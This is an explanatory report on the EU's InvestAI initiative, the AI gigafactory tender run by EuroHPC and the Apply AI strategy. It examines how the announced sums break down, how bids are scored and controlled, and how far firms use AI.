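# InvestAI, AI gigafactories and the EU's AI Continent Action Plan

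## What did the EU announce in 2025, and where are the €200 billion to come from?

InvestAI is an initiative of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to raise €200 billion in public and private investment for artificial intelligence in Europe. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced it on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The total included a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training the most complex AI models. Two months later the Commission included InvestAI in a wider policy paper, the AI Continent Action Plan, which also covers data, skills, firms' use of AI and simpler rules.

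The announcement came amid worry about Europe's economic position. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, had called for an extra €800 billion of public and private investment in the EU every year, as the AI Now Institute reports in *Reorienting European AI and Innovation Policy* (2024). In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a venture to invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure in the United States over four years. Two days before von der Leyen spoke, President Emmanuel Macron promised €109 billion for AI projects in France and called it the French equivalent of Stargate, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment*.

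The EU already had a smaller programme under way. In December 2024 it had picked the first seven "AI factories", publicly funded AI centres built around European supercomputers. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), founded in 2018, runs the programme. The EU, participating states (EU members and some neighbours, such as Norway and Türkiye) and private partners pool money through EuroHPC to buy and run supercomputers.

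### How the total divides

The day before von der Leyen presented the €200 billion in Paris, a group of companies called the EU AI Champions Initiative announced €150 billion. She said the EU would "top up" that pledge with €50 billion, as Fortune reported in *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (2025). The Commission's written announcement, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), gives the €200 billion total and the €20 billion for gigafactories but does not break down the €50 billion.

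For comparison, the European Commission puts all commitments from the EU budget in 2025, including farm subsidies and regional aid, at €206.5 billion. The EU could not have found a second sum of that size, so the Commission said it would "mobilise" the money. In EU finance, this means counting all the money expected to flow into projects that receive public support, whether that money is public or private. The €200 billion is therefore a forecast of total investment, and it depends heavily on how much private money the forecaster assumes will follow each public euro.

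Such forecasts can far exceed the money committed. *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study of EU funding for AI, describes the second European Tech Champions Initiative, a fund of the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending bank, that channels capital to growing technology firms. The bank and its sister fund have committed €1.25 billion of their own money. They hope to raise €15 billion over the initiative's lifetime, and they project up to €80 billion of investment, 64 times their own commitment, once other investors have joined.

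### The private €150 billion

The EU AI Champions Initiative, led by General Catalyst, a venture capital firm from Cambridge, Massachusetts, began with more than 60 European companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and the French AI developer Mistral. Von der Leyen attributed the €150 billion to "providers, investors and industry". But the group's launch text, published by Electronic Specifier as *€150 billion for AI-related opportunities in Europe*, attributes the money to more than 20 investment firms, including Blackstone, KKR and EQT, which "stand ready" to spend it over five years.

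The sum consists of "new capital and previously raised funds", with no split given, so investors already held an unknown part of it. The offer applies only once Europe has created a "competition-driven AI framework" with viable investment opportunities.

Some of this capital might have come to Europe anyway. *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, raises this possibility and notes that venture capital firms put about $17.5 billion into Europe's AI companies in 2025, up from a little over $10 billion the year before. That rise doesn't show whether the pledge made a difference, because 2025 was also its first year. Comparing the pledge with total AI investment is more useful. Spread evenly over five years, €150 billion is €30 billion a year. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated total AI investment in the EU at roughly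 €257 billion for 2023 alone. That estimate covers far more than venture capital, including public spending and the cost of putting AI to use, but it suggests that investors could honour the whole pledge without changing the total very much.

Open Future reads the condition as a demand for deregulation, and Warso and Keseru report that the participating firms urged a two-year pause for parts of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. In 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that extend deadlines and narrow some of the law's high-risk categories. But Warso and Keseru themselves trace the change of course to Draghi's report, which treated regulation as an obstacle to competing with the United States and China, so the investors' condition may not explain the amendments.

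People outside the group cannot yet trace the money. The Communications of the ACM article *Can EU's €200B InvestAI Initiative Close Europe's AI Gap* reports that EU officials declined its reporter's repeated requests to discuss their progress in lining up contributors. A spokesperson pointed by email to the €150 billion pledge, and the Champions' spokeswoman wrote that the investors stood ready but gave no details. By the time Warso and Keseru published in June 2026, the group had more than 110 members, but neither it nor the Commission had explained how the investors would distribute the capital.

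### The public €50 billion

The EU sets spending limits for each policy area in a seven-year budget. The current budget ends in 2027, and the next covers 2028 to 2034. Partway through a budget period, the Commission cannot create new money on its own authority, but it can redirect money within programmes that governments and the European Parliament have already approved. It proposed to start InvestAI this way.

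The European Commission named three sources for the first money:

- Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, which mostly gives grants.
- The Digital Europe Programme, which pays for the roll-out of digital technology and has a budget line for AI.
- InvestEU, which does not spend directly. It is a guarantee: the EU budget promises to cover part of the losses on loans and investments by the EIB and other partners, who can then lend more, or to riskier borrowers, than they otherwise would.

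Member states could add money from their cohesion funds, the EU's support for regional development.

The Commission wanted to combine this money with private capital in what it called a layered fund, "with shares of different risk and return profiles". In the usual design, public money forms the bottom layer, which takes the first losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fund holds €20 million from the EU and €80 million from pension funds. If its projects lose €15 million, the EU bears the whole loss. If they lose €30 million, the EU loses its entire €20 million and the pension funds lose €10 million. This protection draws in cautious investors. But taxpayers carry the largest risk for each euro they put in, and whether they are compensated for it depends on how the fund shares out its profits.

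In February 2025, *Europe not late to the AI race, von der Leyen insists*, an article on the trade site Telecoms.com, remarked that much of the money had clearly been pledged before, through existing programmes. Open Future calls this repackaging a habit of EU policy on AI and gives a later example. In April 2026 the Commission celebrated €1 billion in funding calls for Apply AI, its strategy for increasing the use of AI, but in 2018 it had already aimed to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI, largely from the same two programmes.

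The Commission disclosed where the first money would come from, and its announcement is the critics' main evidence. Moving money can have real effects, and Open Future accepts that the shift from research grants towards commercial use is a genuine change of policy. But moving money between digital projects does not increase total public spending, and the Commission has not published how much of the €50 billion, if any, would be new spending.

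### What became of the sums

In February 2025 the EU announced a "new European fund of €20 billion". By April this had become the InvestAI Facility, which the Commission would design with the EIB "with a view to mobilise" €20 billion. Unlike a €20 billion fund, a facility that mobilises €20 billion may hold only a fraction of that sum.

The Commission planned to define the facility by the end of 2025. On 4 December 2025 it signed a memorandum with the EIB and the bank's sister institution, the European Investment Fund, that names the three as partners and commits none of them to an amount. Warso and Keseru found the legal and financial structure still unfinished in June 2026. A month later EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, published a summary of their study, *The EU spends billions on AI, but can anyone track the money?* (2026), according to which the facility had raised no private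 capital. (The summary gives the facility's size as €50 billion, apparently confusing it with the EU's whole share.)

The EU set a firmer figure in January 2026, when a new regulation gave EuroHPC the task of supporting gigafactories and allowed the EU to contribute up to €4.12 billion to EuroHPC, about 8% of the €50 billion. *Who Controls Europe's AI Future?* (Open Future, 2026) treated the €4.12 billion as the EU's direct contribution to gigafactories, but the later study by Warso and Keseru corrects that reading, since the ceiling covers everything EuroHPC does, including its supercomputers and AI factories. The gigafactory tender that opened in July 2026 has a headline value of €30 billion, but only about €1 billion of that was committed at the time, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026).

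| Sum | Date | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| €200 billion | February 2025 | Target for public and private investment together |
| €150 billion | February 2025 | Conditional pledge by investors, partly from funds they had already raised |
| €50 billion | February 2025 | The EU's announced share, without a published breakdown |
| €20 billion | February 2025 | Gigafactory fund, from April 2025 a mobilisation target |
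| €4.12 billion | January 2026 | Legal ceiling on the EU's contribution to all of EuroHPC |

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public official account of how much of the €200 billion has been committed or spent. The entry for *InvestAI* (2026) in the OECD's register of AI policies, dated May 2026, repeats the targets but gives no spending figures. In late November, the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's accounts, listed no publication with a title on InvestAI or gigafactories. The closest were a special report on EU funding for innovation and competitiveness and the annual report on joint undertakings, a category that includes EuroHPC.

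Such an account would be hard to produce even with good will. The auditors had already criticised vague investment targets and poor monitoring in 2024, as heise online reported in *EU Court of Auditors*. They recommended that the Commission label AI spending in the same way across all its programmes. The Commission refused, citing cost and administrative burden, and national governments backed it. An AI project paid for from a regional fund is therefore recorded as general digital spending, and an outsider has to find it by searching project descriptions for keywords.

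### The five parts of the Action Plan

The European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* of 9 April 2025 is a "communication", a statement of intentions with no legal force and no budget of its own. It has five parts, each with a list of actions with dates. The table gives one action from each part.

| Part | Measure | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Open the official call for up to five gigafactories | Last quarter of 2025 |
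| Data | Set up Data Labs at the AI factories, to pool and clean data from sectors such as health and energy | Second half of 2025 |
| Use of AI | Adopt the Apply AI strategy for industry and public services | Third quarter of 2025 |
| Skills | Launch an AI Skills Academy, with fellowships and a pilot degree in generative AI | Second quarter of 2025 |
| Simpler rules | Open a free help desk for firms with questions about the AI Act | July 2025 |

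The Commission adopted Apply AI on 8 October 2025, about a week late. The gigafactory call opened on 30 July 2026, seven months late. Nearly all the plan's targets are dates like these, by which the Commission or EuroHPC would launch something, so the EU can meet them without any firm training a better model or using more AI. One of the few targets for an outcome is to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission tied that target to a separate law, the Cloud and AI Development Act.

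### AI factories and AI gigafactories

Both kinds of centre depend on AI accelerators, chips specialised for training and running AI models. Most of the computation in an AI model consists of simple multiplications, and an accelerator performs thousands of these at once, while an ordinary processor works through a few tasks at a time. The best-known maker of accelerators is the American company Nvidia.

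An AI factory combines a supercomputer full of such chips with data, training courses and advisers. The best equipped have up to 25,000 accelerators. The EU and national governments pay for most of it, and start-ups, smaller firms and researchers apply for computing time through EuroHPC. EuroHPC selected the current 19 AI factories in three rounds between December 2024 and October 2025. There are also 13 "antennas", offices that give users elsewhere remote access to a factory's supercomputer.

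The AI factories' limits are part of the case for building larger facilities. In *The European Union's AI Factories*, the think tank interface judged the first thirteen suited to research on medium-sized models but insufficient to boost commercial AI across the EU at scale.

The European Commission defines a gigafactory as having more than 100,000 accelerators, at least four times as many as the largest AI factory. It wants gigafactories to train models with hundreds of trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Ownership also differs from that of AI factories, since private consortia are to build and run gigafactories and provide most of the money, with the EU and participating states as minority funders.

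The number of chips is a rough measure of a centre's computing capacity, because each generation of accelerators is faster than the last. Analysts often convert capacity into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, an accelerator launched in 2022. If a newer chip has two and a half times the capacity of an H100, a centre with 100,000 of them has 250,000 H100-equivalents. Two gigafactories that both meet the Commission's definition could therefore differ several-fold in computing capacity, depending on which chips their owners buy and when.

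The planned number of gigafactories has grown from four in the Paris announcement to "up to 5" in the Action Plan and seven in the tender. For these seven, the EU is offering €10 billion of public money and hopes to attract €20 billion from private investors, as McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*.

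## How is an AI gigafactory chosen, paid for and controlled?

EuroHPC selects the gigafactories through a tender in which consortia compete for long-term contracts to sell computing time to the EU and participating states.

### From call for interest to tender

The Commission began with an informal call for expressions of interest, which ran from 9 April to 20 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025). ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that it drew 77 proposals, with potential sites in countries including Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Spain. The replies were not binding, and the Commission used them to identify possible consortia and work out the rules.

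EuroHPC could not yet act on them, because its founding law covered supercomputers and AI factories but not gigafactories. In July 2025 the Commission proposed an amendment without an impact assessment, the usual study of a new EU law's costs and effects, arguing that the change was narrow. National governments adopted the amendment on 16 January 2026 as the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026). It requires every gigafactory to be in an EU member state, limits the EU's share of the cost and requires participating states to pay at least as much as the EU. A government that wants a gigafactory must also promise its share before the call opens.

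That last condition was hard to meet quickly. EuroHPC had planned the call for "February 2026 or later" (*FAQs AI Gigafactories*). In March 2026, the European AI Forum, a network of national AI associations, warned in a letter that the deadlines were a serious problem for countries that had already settled their 2026 budgets (EAIF, 2026). The tender opened on 30 July.

### Two sizes and two phases

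EuroHPC's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) contains the detailed rules. EuroHPC based the required capacity on JUPITER, a German supercomputer that serves the most powerful AI factory and has a capacity of about 24,000 H100-equivalents. A gigafactory must have three to four times as much, so the minimum is 75,000 H100-equivalents for a medium site and 100,000 for a large one.

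| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity in phase 1 (H100-equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum capacity in phase 2 (H100-equivalents) | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

After signing, a consortium has at most 18 months to build phase 1 and pass a technical audit. Public payments then run for five years. A consortium that signed in March 2027 would have to open by September 2028 and would receive its last phase 1 payment in 2033. Phase 2 begins only when the EU has found more money, and the consortium then has up to 12 months to expand.

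Only phase 1 has firm funding, and in that phase a medium site needs hardly more capacity than JUPITER already has. Together the seven sites would start with at least 220,000 H100-equivalents and grow to at least 600,000. If phase 2 is never funded, the EU may have paid for seven large data centres, none of which would be required to reach the size that defines a gigafactory.

A consortium may split its gigafactory between several places in one country, or between several countries with one site in each, as long as one site eventually reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents. If a cross-border project has one full-scale site and smaller ones, the EU divides its purchases between them in proportion to their capacity. For example, if a large project starts with 40,000 H100-equivalents in one country and 10,000 in another, the EU spends €160 million at the first site and €40 million at the second.

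### A purchase instead of a grant

The regulation gave the EU two ways to support a gigafactory. It could pay for part of the computing equipment and own that part for at least five years, or it could promise to buy computing time. EuroHPC chose to buy computing time, an arrangement that Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes as "guaranteed demand".

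The consortium raises capital from shareholders and lenders and builds the site. At the start, EuroHPC and the participating states sign contracts to buy a share of its computing time at an agreed price, which they pay in instalments once the site opens. The public buyers therefore spend nothing during construction, and lenders know that the site will have at least one reliable customer.

The public buyers want software and services as well as computing power. At a medium site, half of the computing time they buy in phase 1 comes with a managed platform on which developers can train and adapt models. The other half comes as finished services, such as ready-to-use models for public offices and small firms. At a large site, the split is 60 to 40. The EU will give its share of the time free to public bodies, EU-funded research projects, and smaller firms for their own innovation.

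How much capacity this buys depends on the price. Suppose, for illustration, that a large site charges €2 per hour for one H100-equivalent. The EU and the participating states together spend €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year, which pays for 40 million hours a year. That is enough to run about 4,600 H100-equivalents around the clock, or about 11% of the site's minimum capacity in phase 1. The consortium would have to sell the rest to other customers.

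Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, says the gigafactories look "more like a public subsidy for private enterprise" than like the EU's earlier public supercomputers. Whether he is right depends largely on whether public bodies pay more than the market rate. EuroHPC expects a bulk discount and gives cheaper bids a higher score. But even at a fair price, a five-year guarantee helps a consortium by making loans easier to get.

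### What the 17% covers

The regulation caps the EU's share at 17% of a site's IT capital expenditure. EuroHPC counts accelerators, storage, networks, racks, machine cooling and the first software licences towards this spending. The consortium alone pays for land, buildings, general utilities and running costs. Since participating states must at least match the EU's contribution, public buyers can together cover about 34% of the IT spending.

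Lockwood concludes that the consortium has to cover the other 66%, which is correct over the life of the contract. But the consortium must first raise the whole sum, because the public payments start only once the site starts operating.

Some of the money counted as national contributions may also come from the EU. The regulation allows governments to use their allocations from the Recovery and Resilience Facility, the EU's pandemic recovery fund, if they transferred the money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026. They may use cohesion funds as well.

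### How the €30 billion adds up

The EU has firmly committed €1 billion from its current long-term budget, with €100 million for each of four medium sites and €200 million for each of three large ones. Phase 2 funding would be €4 billion, with €400 million for each medium site and €800 million for each large one. This money depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments and the European Parliament have yet to agree, and EuroHPC's contracts do not oblige the EU to pay it.

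| Source | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €1 billion | Up to €4 billion | Up to €5 billion |
| Participating states, matching the EU | €1 billion | Up to €4 billion | Up to €5 billion |
| Private investors | No split published | No split published | €20 billion hoped for |
| All sources | | | €30 billion |

EuroHPC's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) presents the private figure as expected investment that public purchases should help to "unlock". Firm public funding, including the matching national money for phase 1, comes to €2 billion, about 7% of the total.

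Adding the two halves is also questionable, because one is payment for a service and the other is investment in construction. A consortium can use the public payments to repay its investors, and the total then counts the same cost twice. EuroHPC puts the cost of a gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more, so seven would cost at least €28–35 billion. Private investors and lenders would have to advance nearly all of that in phases, not just €20 billion.

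The 17% cap could also reduce the public money. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a large site would need about €5.9 billion of IT capital expenditure (€1 billion divided by 0.17). That is more than the estimated €4–5 billion for a whole gigafactory, including buildings. Even if a €5 billion site spent its entire budget on computing equipment, the EU could contribute no more than €850 million. A medium site would need only €2.9 billion of IT capital expenditure to reach its €500 million ceiling.

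EuroHPC's estimate is a minimum and covers both sizes, so a large site may well cost more. But a consortium that builds only the required 100,000 H100-equivalents would have to spend about €59,000 on each to reach €5.9 billion. Newer accelerators tend to deliver the same capacity for less money, so probably only consortia that build well beyond the required capacity can reach the full sum.

### How EuroHPC ranks the bids

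Bidders must first show that they can do the work. A consortium and its partners need an average turnover above €200 million a year. Within the past three years they must have built a data centre with an IT load of at least 5 megawatts and operated one of that size. The size requirement is low, since a full gigafactory needs at least 24 times as much power.

Independent experts then give each bid up to 100 points for quality. Technical quality and financial soundness count for 40% each, and the expected benefit to Europe's AI sector for 20%. A bid with fewer than 60 points is out. For the rest, EuroHPC calculates a final score:

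Final score = 0.5 × quality + 0.25 × scale and service + 0.25 × price

Each part has a maximum of 100 points. For scale and service, half of the points are for capacity and half are for the range and quality of the services. For price, the cheapest bid gets 100 points and a bid that costs twice as much gets 50. EuroHPC compares prices per unit of computing performance, so a bidder with fast chips may charge more per chip.

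For example, a bid might score 80 points for quality, 70 for scale and service, and 80 for price because it costs 25% more than the cheapest bid. Its final score would be 40 + 17.5 + 20 = 77.5. Matching the cheapest price would add 5 points. So would planning a large site for 200,000 H100-equivalents in phase 2 instead of 100,000, but capacity above 200,000 adds no points.

Selection depends on national funding as well as this ranking. EuroHPC only considers sites in countries whose governments have committed money in writing. If a government will pay for only one gigafactory and two bids from its territory come first and second, EuroHPC replaces the second with a lower-ranked bid from another country. Good bids that miss out go on a reserve list for 12 months, which EuroHPC can extend by up to another 12, in case more EU money becomes available. EuroHPC's governing board, which includes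 the Commission and the participating states, makes the final decision.

### Who controls a gigafactory

Every consortium needs a coordinator, a company or public body that leads the project and signs the contracts. The coordinator must have its headquarters in the EU, and EU owners must control it. To judge control, EuroHPC checks veto rights, board seats, and commercial and financial ties as well as who holds most of the shares. A company with 60% European ownership could therefore fail if an American investor held a veto over its main decisions. The site's operator must also be established in an EU country, so Norway and Türkiye can take part in EuroHPC but cannot host a gigafactory.

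Foreign firms may join a consortium in other roles. EuroHPC accepts companies from the participating states, from countries associated with certain EU programmes, from OECD members and from countries with suitable technology agreements with the EU. Eligible countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, but not China or Taiwan. EuroHPC says it allows this because the EU market may not supply everything a gigafactory needs.

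Some countries' laws can compel a company to hand over data that it stores abroad. To prevent foreign authorities from obtaining data this way, the operator must store and process all data on the site's core activities inside the EU, under the law of a member state. Staff of the operator or the coordinator must run the critical systems from within the EU, and a consortium may not subcontract core technical work to companies established outside the EU. These conditions do not fully apply to how large customers, including hyperscalers, run the capacity they rent.

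A gigafactory may serve customers from anywhere, but the operator has to screen all of them, including those who get access through a large customer. The European AI Forum had wanted EuroHPC to reserve capacity for European users and to admit others only with prior approval, where that served European interests. The final rules require approval only for access agreements with non-EU entities that might raise concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests.

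That approval comes from a public governance body, which each gigafactory must have. Its members represent the Commission and the states that pay for the site. They can block a change of ownership, a move of critical assets out of the EU, a major financial restructuring or a change in the site's strategic purpose. They have no say in daily management, so their influence over prices and customers depends mainly on the terms EuroHPC has written into the contract.

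### Delays and bidders

Bidders originally had until 12 November 2026, and EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that EuroHPC did this because it had received no offers. Even if true, this is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders have little reason to submit an application of up to 300 pages early.

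On 5 November EuroHPC kept the 3 December deadline for large sites but extended the deadline for medium ones to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could "complete their national budgetary procedures and submit financial commitments". This suggests that some governments had still not made the financial commitments that the regulation required before the call opened. EuroHPC also discarded every draft and finished bid in its system for technical reasons and asked bidders to submit again. It did not disclose whether any bids had been finished.

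The delay leaves less time for the medium sites. Their €400 million of firm EU money comes from a budget that ends in December 2027, less than eleven months after the new deadline. In that time EuroHPC has to evaluate the bids, choose the winners and sign the contracts.

At least three groups have announced plans to bid:

- AION, a French consortium, includes the telecoms companies Iliad and Orange, the power company EDF and the IT firm Capgemini. It plans several sites in France, with 100 megawatts at first and eventually one gigawatt, according to Maddyness' *Iliad brings Orange, EDF, Hugging Face, Kyutai, Quandela and Artefact together* (2026). ICTbusiness' *French Consortium to Bid for EU Funds for AI Gigafactory* puts the possible cost at around €10 billion, about twice EuroHPC's estimate.
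- A Nordic-Baltic group consists of Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the cloud firms Nscale and Verda, and the energy storage company Skeleton, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. It would divide its capacity between Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026) adds. Nscale is British, so it can belong to the consortium but cannot coordinate it.
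- Portugal wants a gigafactory at Sines, a port with undersea cable connections. The state development bank, Banco Português de Fomento, is steering the bid, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time, as The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports. That is exactly the national share that a large site needs in phase 1.

By 5 December 2026, two days after the deadline for the large sites, there appeared to be no public count of the bids. EuroHPC treats bids as confidential and releases no information about awards until it has notified the bidders, so the lack of a count does not indicate that the tender failed.

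## How does the EU mean to get AI used by firms and public bodies?

Most European firms do not use AI, and more computing capacity will not help them until they have a use for it. The Commission adopted Apply AI in October 2025 to try to increase AI use through advice, training, pilot projects and public purchasing.

### How many firms use AI

In 2025, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier and 7.7% in 2021. The Brussels Times reported these figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, in *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Nearly all the growth came after 2023, when the share was still 8.1%, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). The most common use was analysing written language, so the new chatbots probably explain much of the rise. The share ranged from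 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

Large firms, those with 250 or more employees, are far more likely to use AI than smaller ones. The table's EU figures by firm size are Eurostat's for 2024, as quoted in Inzonex's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026*. The newer national figures come from Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, and from *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) by Latvia's statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde.

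| Share of firms using AI | Small (10–49 employees) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2024 | 11% | 21% | 41% | 13.5% |
| Ireland, 2025 | 17.2% | 28.6% | 57.7% | 20.2% |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15.3% | 28.8% | 62.9% | 18.5% |

In 2025, Ireland's overall share was almost the same as the EU's, so its breakdown is probably a fair guide to the EU's.

A firm counts as a user if it has at least one AI technology, however little it uses it. Manufacturers that use AI do so most often for marketing and sales (30.4%) and administration or management (27.1%), which means that much of the AI in manufacturing is used in the office rather than on the production line. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports a higher figure from an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey, in which 42% of small, medium-sized and somewhat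 larger firms said they used AI or "algorithmic management". But algorithmic management includes scheduling and monitoring software that may contain no AI, and most users called their use limited and experimental.

The EU's Digital Decade programme of 2022 set a target for 75% of firms to use cloud services, big data or AI by 2030. A firm needs to use only one of the three, so it can count towards the target without using AI. In Finland 85% of firms already use cloud services, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). For AI alone to reach 75% by 2030, the share of EU firms using it would have to grow by 11 percentage points a year, compared with 6.5 points in 2025. Finland's share grew faster than that, rising by 17 points in a single year to 55% in spring 2026.

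### What Apply AI contains

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) covers eleven sectors: healthcare, robotics, manufacturing, defence and space, transport, telecoms, energy, climate, farming and food, culture and media, and the public sector. Each has one or more "flagship" actions.

In healthcare, the Commission plans a network of AI-powered screening centres, mainly for cancer and heart disease, by mid-2027. The centres would test AI tools on site before doctors rely on them, because a tool that reads scans well in one hospital may do worse in another with different machines and patients. They would also bring the tools to areas that lack specialists, and give developers access to European collections of cancer images and genetic data.

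In transport, the "Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities" would run self-driving services from European providers on real streets. The Commission says overlapping EU and national rules make such vehicles hard to test and approve, so the cities are also meant as places to sort out the rules.

The "AI first" principle applies across all eleven sectors. The Commission encourages firms and public bodies to consider AI when solving a problem, to weigh its benefits and risks, and to build on European products. This advice is not binding. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, welcomed it on the day of the launch as an "important shift in awareness" (*EU aims to make “AI first” a guiding principle*, 2025). The AI ethicist Virginia Dignum argues in *Apply AI* (2026) that an organisation should first ask what it wants to achieve and whether AI is the right means at all, and that a default in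 favour of AI puts the burden of proof on those who doubt. Her objection has limited force for private firms, which bear the cost of a bad purchase themselves, but it is stronger for public bodies, whose decisions affect people who cannot go elsewhere. The Commission planned to write "AI first" into its guidance on public IT systems by mid-2026.

The Commission also wants public bodies to buy "European-made open source AI solutions", and hopes that their demand will help start-ups grow. With open-source software, an administration can inspect the code, adapt it and run it on its own servers, which makes it easier to change supplier. To encourage these purchases, the Commission promised a shared collection of reusable tools, model contract clauses for buying AI, and up to four pilot projects that use generative AI for tasks such as dealing with citizens' questions. A city can still buy an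 American product, however, because the preference is not a purchasing rule.

For smaller firms, the main instrument is the network of European Digital Innovation Hubs, more than 250 local advice centres that the Commission and the member states set up to help firms use digital technology. They cover over 85% of the EU's regions. The Commission has refocused them as "Experience Centres for AI". It reasons that many small firms fear AI is too complicated or too expensive, that most products on the market suit larger companies, and that small firms need advice from somebody who isn't selling anything. The Commission also wants the hubs to promote European AI products, so they are not entirely neutral.

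Two other parts are less directly linked to adoption. The Frontier AI Initiative brings companies and universities together to develop advanced European models. Winners of its competitions get free time on EuroHPC's supercomputers and make their models openly available, including to public authorities. The Apply AI Alliance is a forum in which companies, researchers, unions and civil society groups can tell the Commission what holds AI back in their sector.

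### What a manufacturer could get

Suppose a metal parts manufacturer with 180 employees has never bought an AI system and wants cameras that spot faulty pieces on its production line.

A firm or public body would start at the nearest innovation hub. The hub's advisers could help it judge whether its idea for using AI is worth the money, find suitable equipment and suppliers, and train staff. They could also point it to European products, because the Commission planned to invite AI companies to offer their models and systems through the hubs.

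The next difficulty is data, because the system needs pictures of many faulty parts to learn what a fault looks like, and a well-run factory makes few of them. The Commission wants manufacturers to pool such data through a trusted third party, so that competitors can train a model on all the pictures without seeing each other's. The Data Labs at the AI factories are supposed to help with this, and the Commission adopted the Data Union Strategy in November 2025 to open up more large, high-quality datasets. A developer would then adapt an existing image model to the pooled pictures, a job small enough for an AI factory or even a few rented accelerators.

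If the firm also has legal questions, the AI Act's help desk has an online compliance checker and answers individual questions. A camera that only sorts parts would probably not fall under the law's strictest rules, but one that also stops a machine to protect workers might. The AI Skills Academy is to offer short courses for particular sectors and jobs, preferably with a certificate. The Commission is also funding executive master's programmes for people who combine AI with knowledge of an industry.

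The firm would still have to pay for the cameras, because Apply AI has no general subsidy for buying AI. Its money for manufacturing goes to developing models and to "acceleration pipelines", projects that take AI products from the laboratory to the factory floor. The firm could join such a project as a test site, but it would need partners and a successful application, and the process would take time.

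### How much money there is

The Commission said it was "mobilising around EUR 1 billion" for the strategy. According to a footnote, the money comes "notably" from Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme, EU4Health and Creative Europe (which funds culture and media). All four programmes already existed. Like the first money for InvestAI, then, this is not new spending.

Split evenly among the eleven sectors, €1 billion comes to about €91 million each. If the EU's 2.2 million manufacturing firms received the whole sum, each would get about €450. The strategy can therefore raise adoption noticeably only if the projects it pays for persuade many other firms to spend their own money. The Commission expects "important leverage effects" but does not quantify them.

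The Commission argues that money is only part of the problem. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen on the Apply AI Strategy*, the responsible commissioner said that Europe starts from a strong position because its companies lead the world market in industrial automation and its start-ups already build AI for sectors from energy to defence. If such firms mainly lack advice, skills and legal certainty, a modest programme could help them a great deal. The October survey supports this argument only in part, because firms named high costs as well as a shortage of skills as obstacles. The hubs can help with skills but can do much less about costs.

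### What the Commission had delivered by late 2026

In an annex to the strategy, the European Commission gives a target date for every action. Of the 38 flagship actions, 18 were to be finished or under way by the end of September 2026, another 13 are due by the end of the year, and seven are due in 2027. Much of the programme was therefore not meant to show results yet.

The clearest progress is in spending and organisation. The AI Act help desk opened in October 2025, and by April 2026 the Commission had issued the €1 billion in funding calls. These calls only invite applications, so the projects come later. On 17 November 2026 the Commission held an Apply AI Summit for nearly 1,000 participants and gave a new award to three start-ups, according to the European Commission's *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake*. The announcement marks the strategy's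 first anniversary but gives no figures for firms helped or systems installed.

Other work was at an earlier stage. The day after the summit, national officials on the AI Board, which coordinates the AI Act, heard updates on getting European AI products to smaller firms and on national rules for testing self-driving vehicles (European Commission, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting*, 2026). The Ambition Cities, due by the end of December, depend on such rules.

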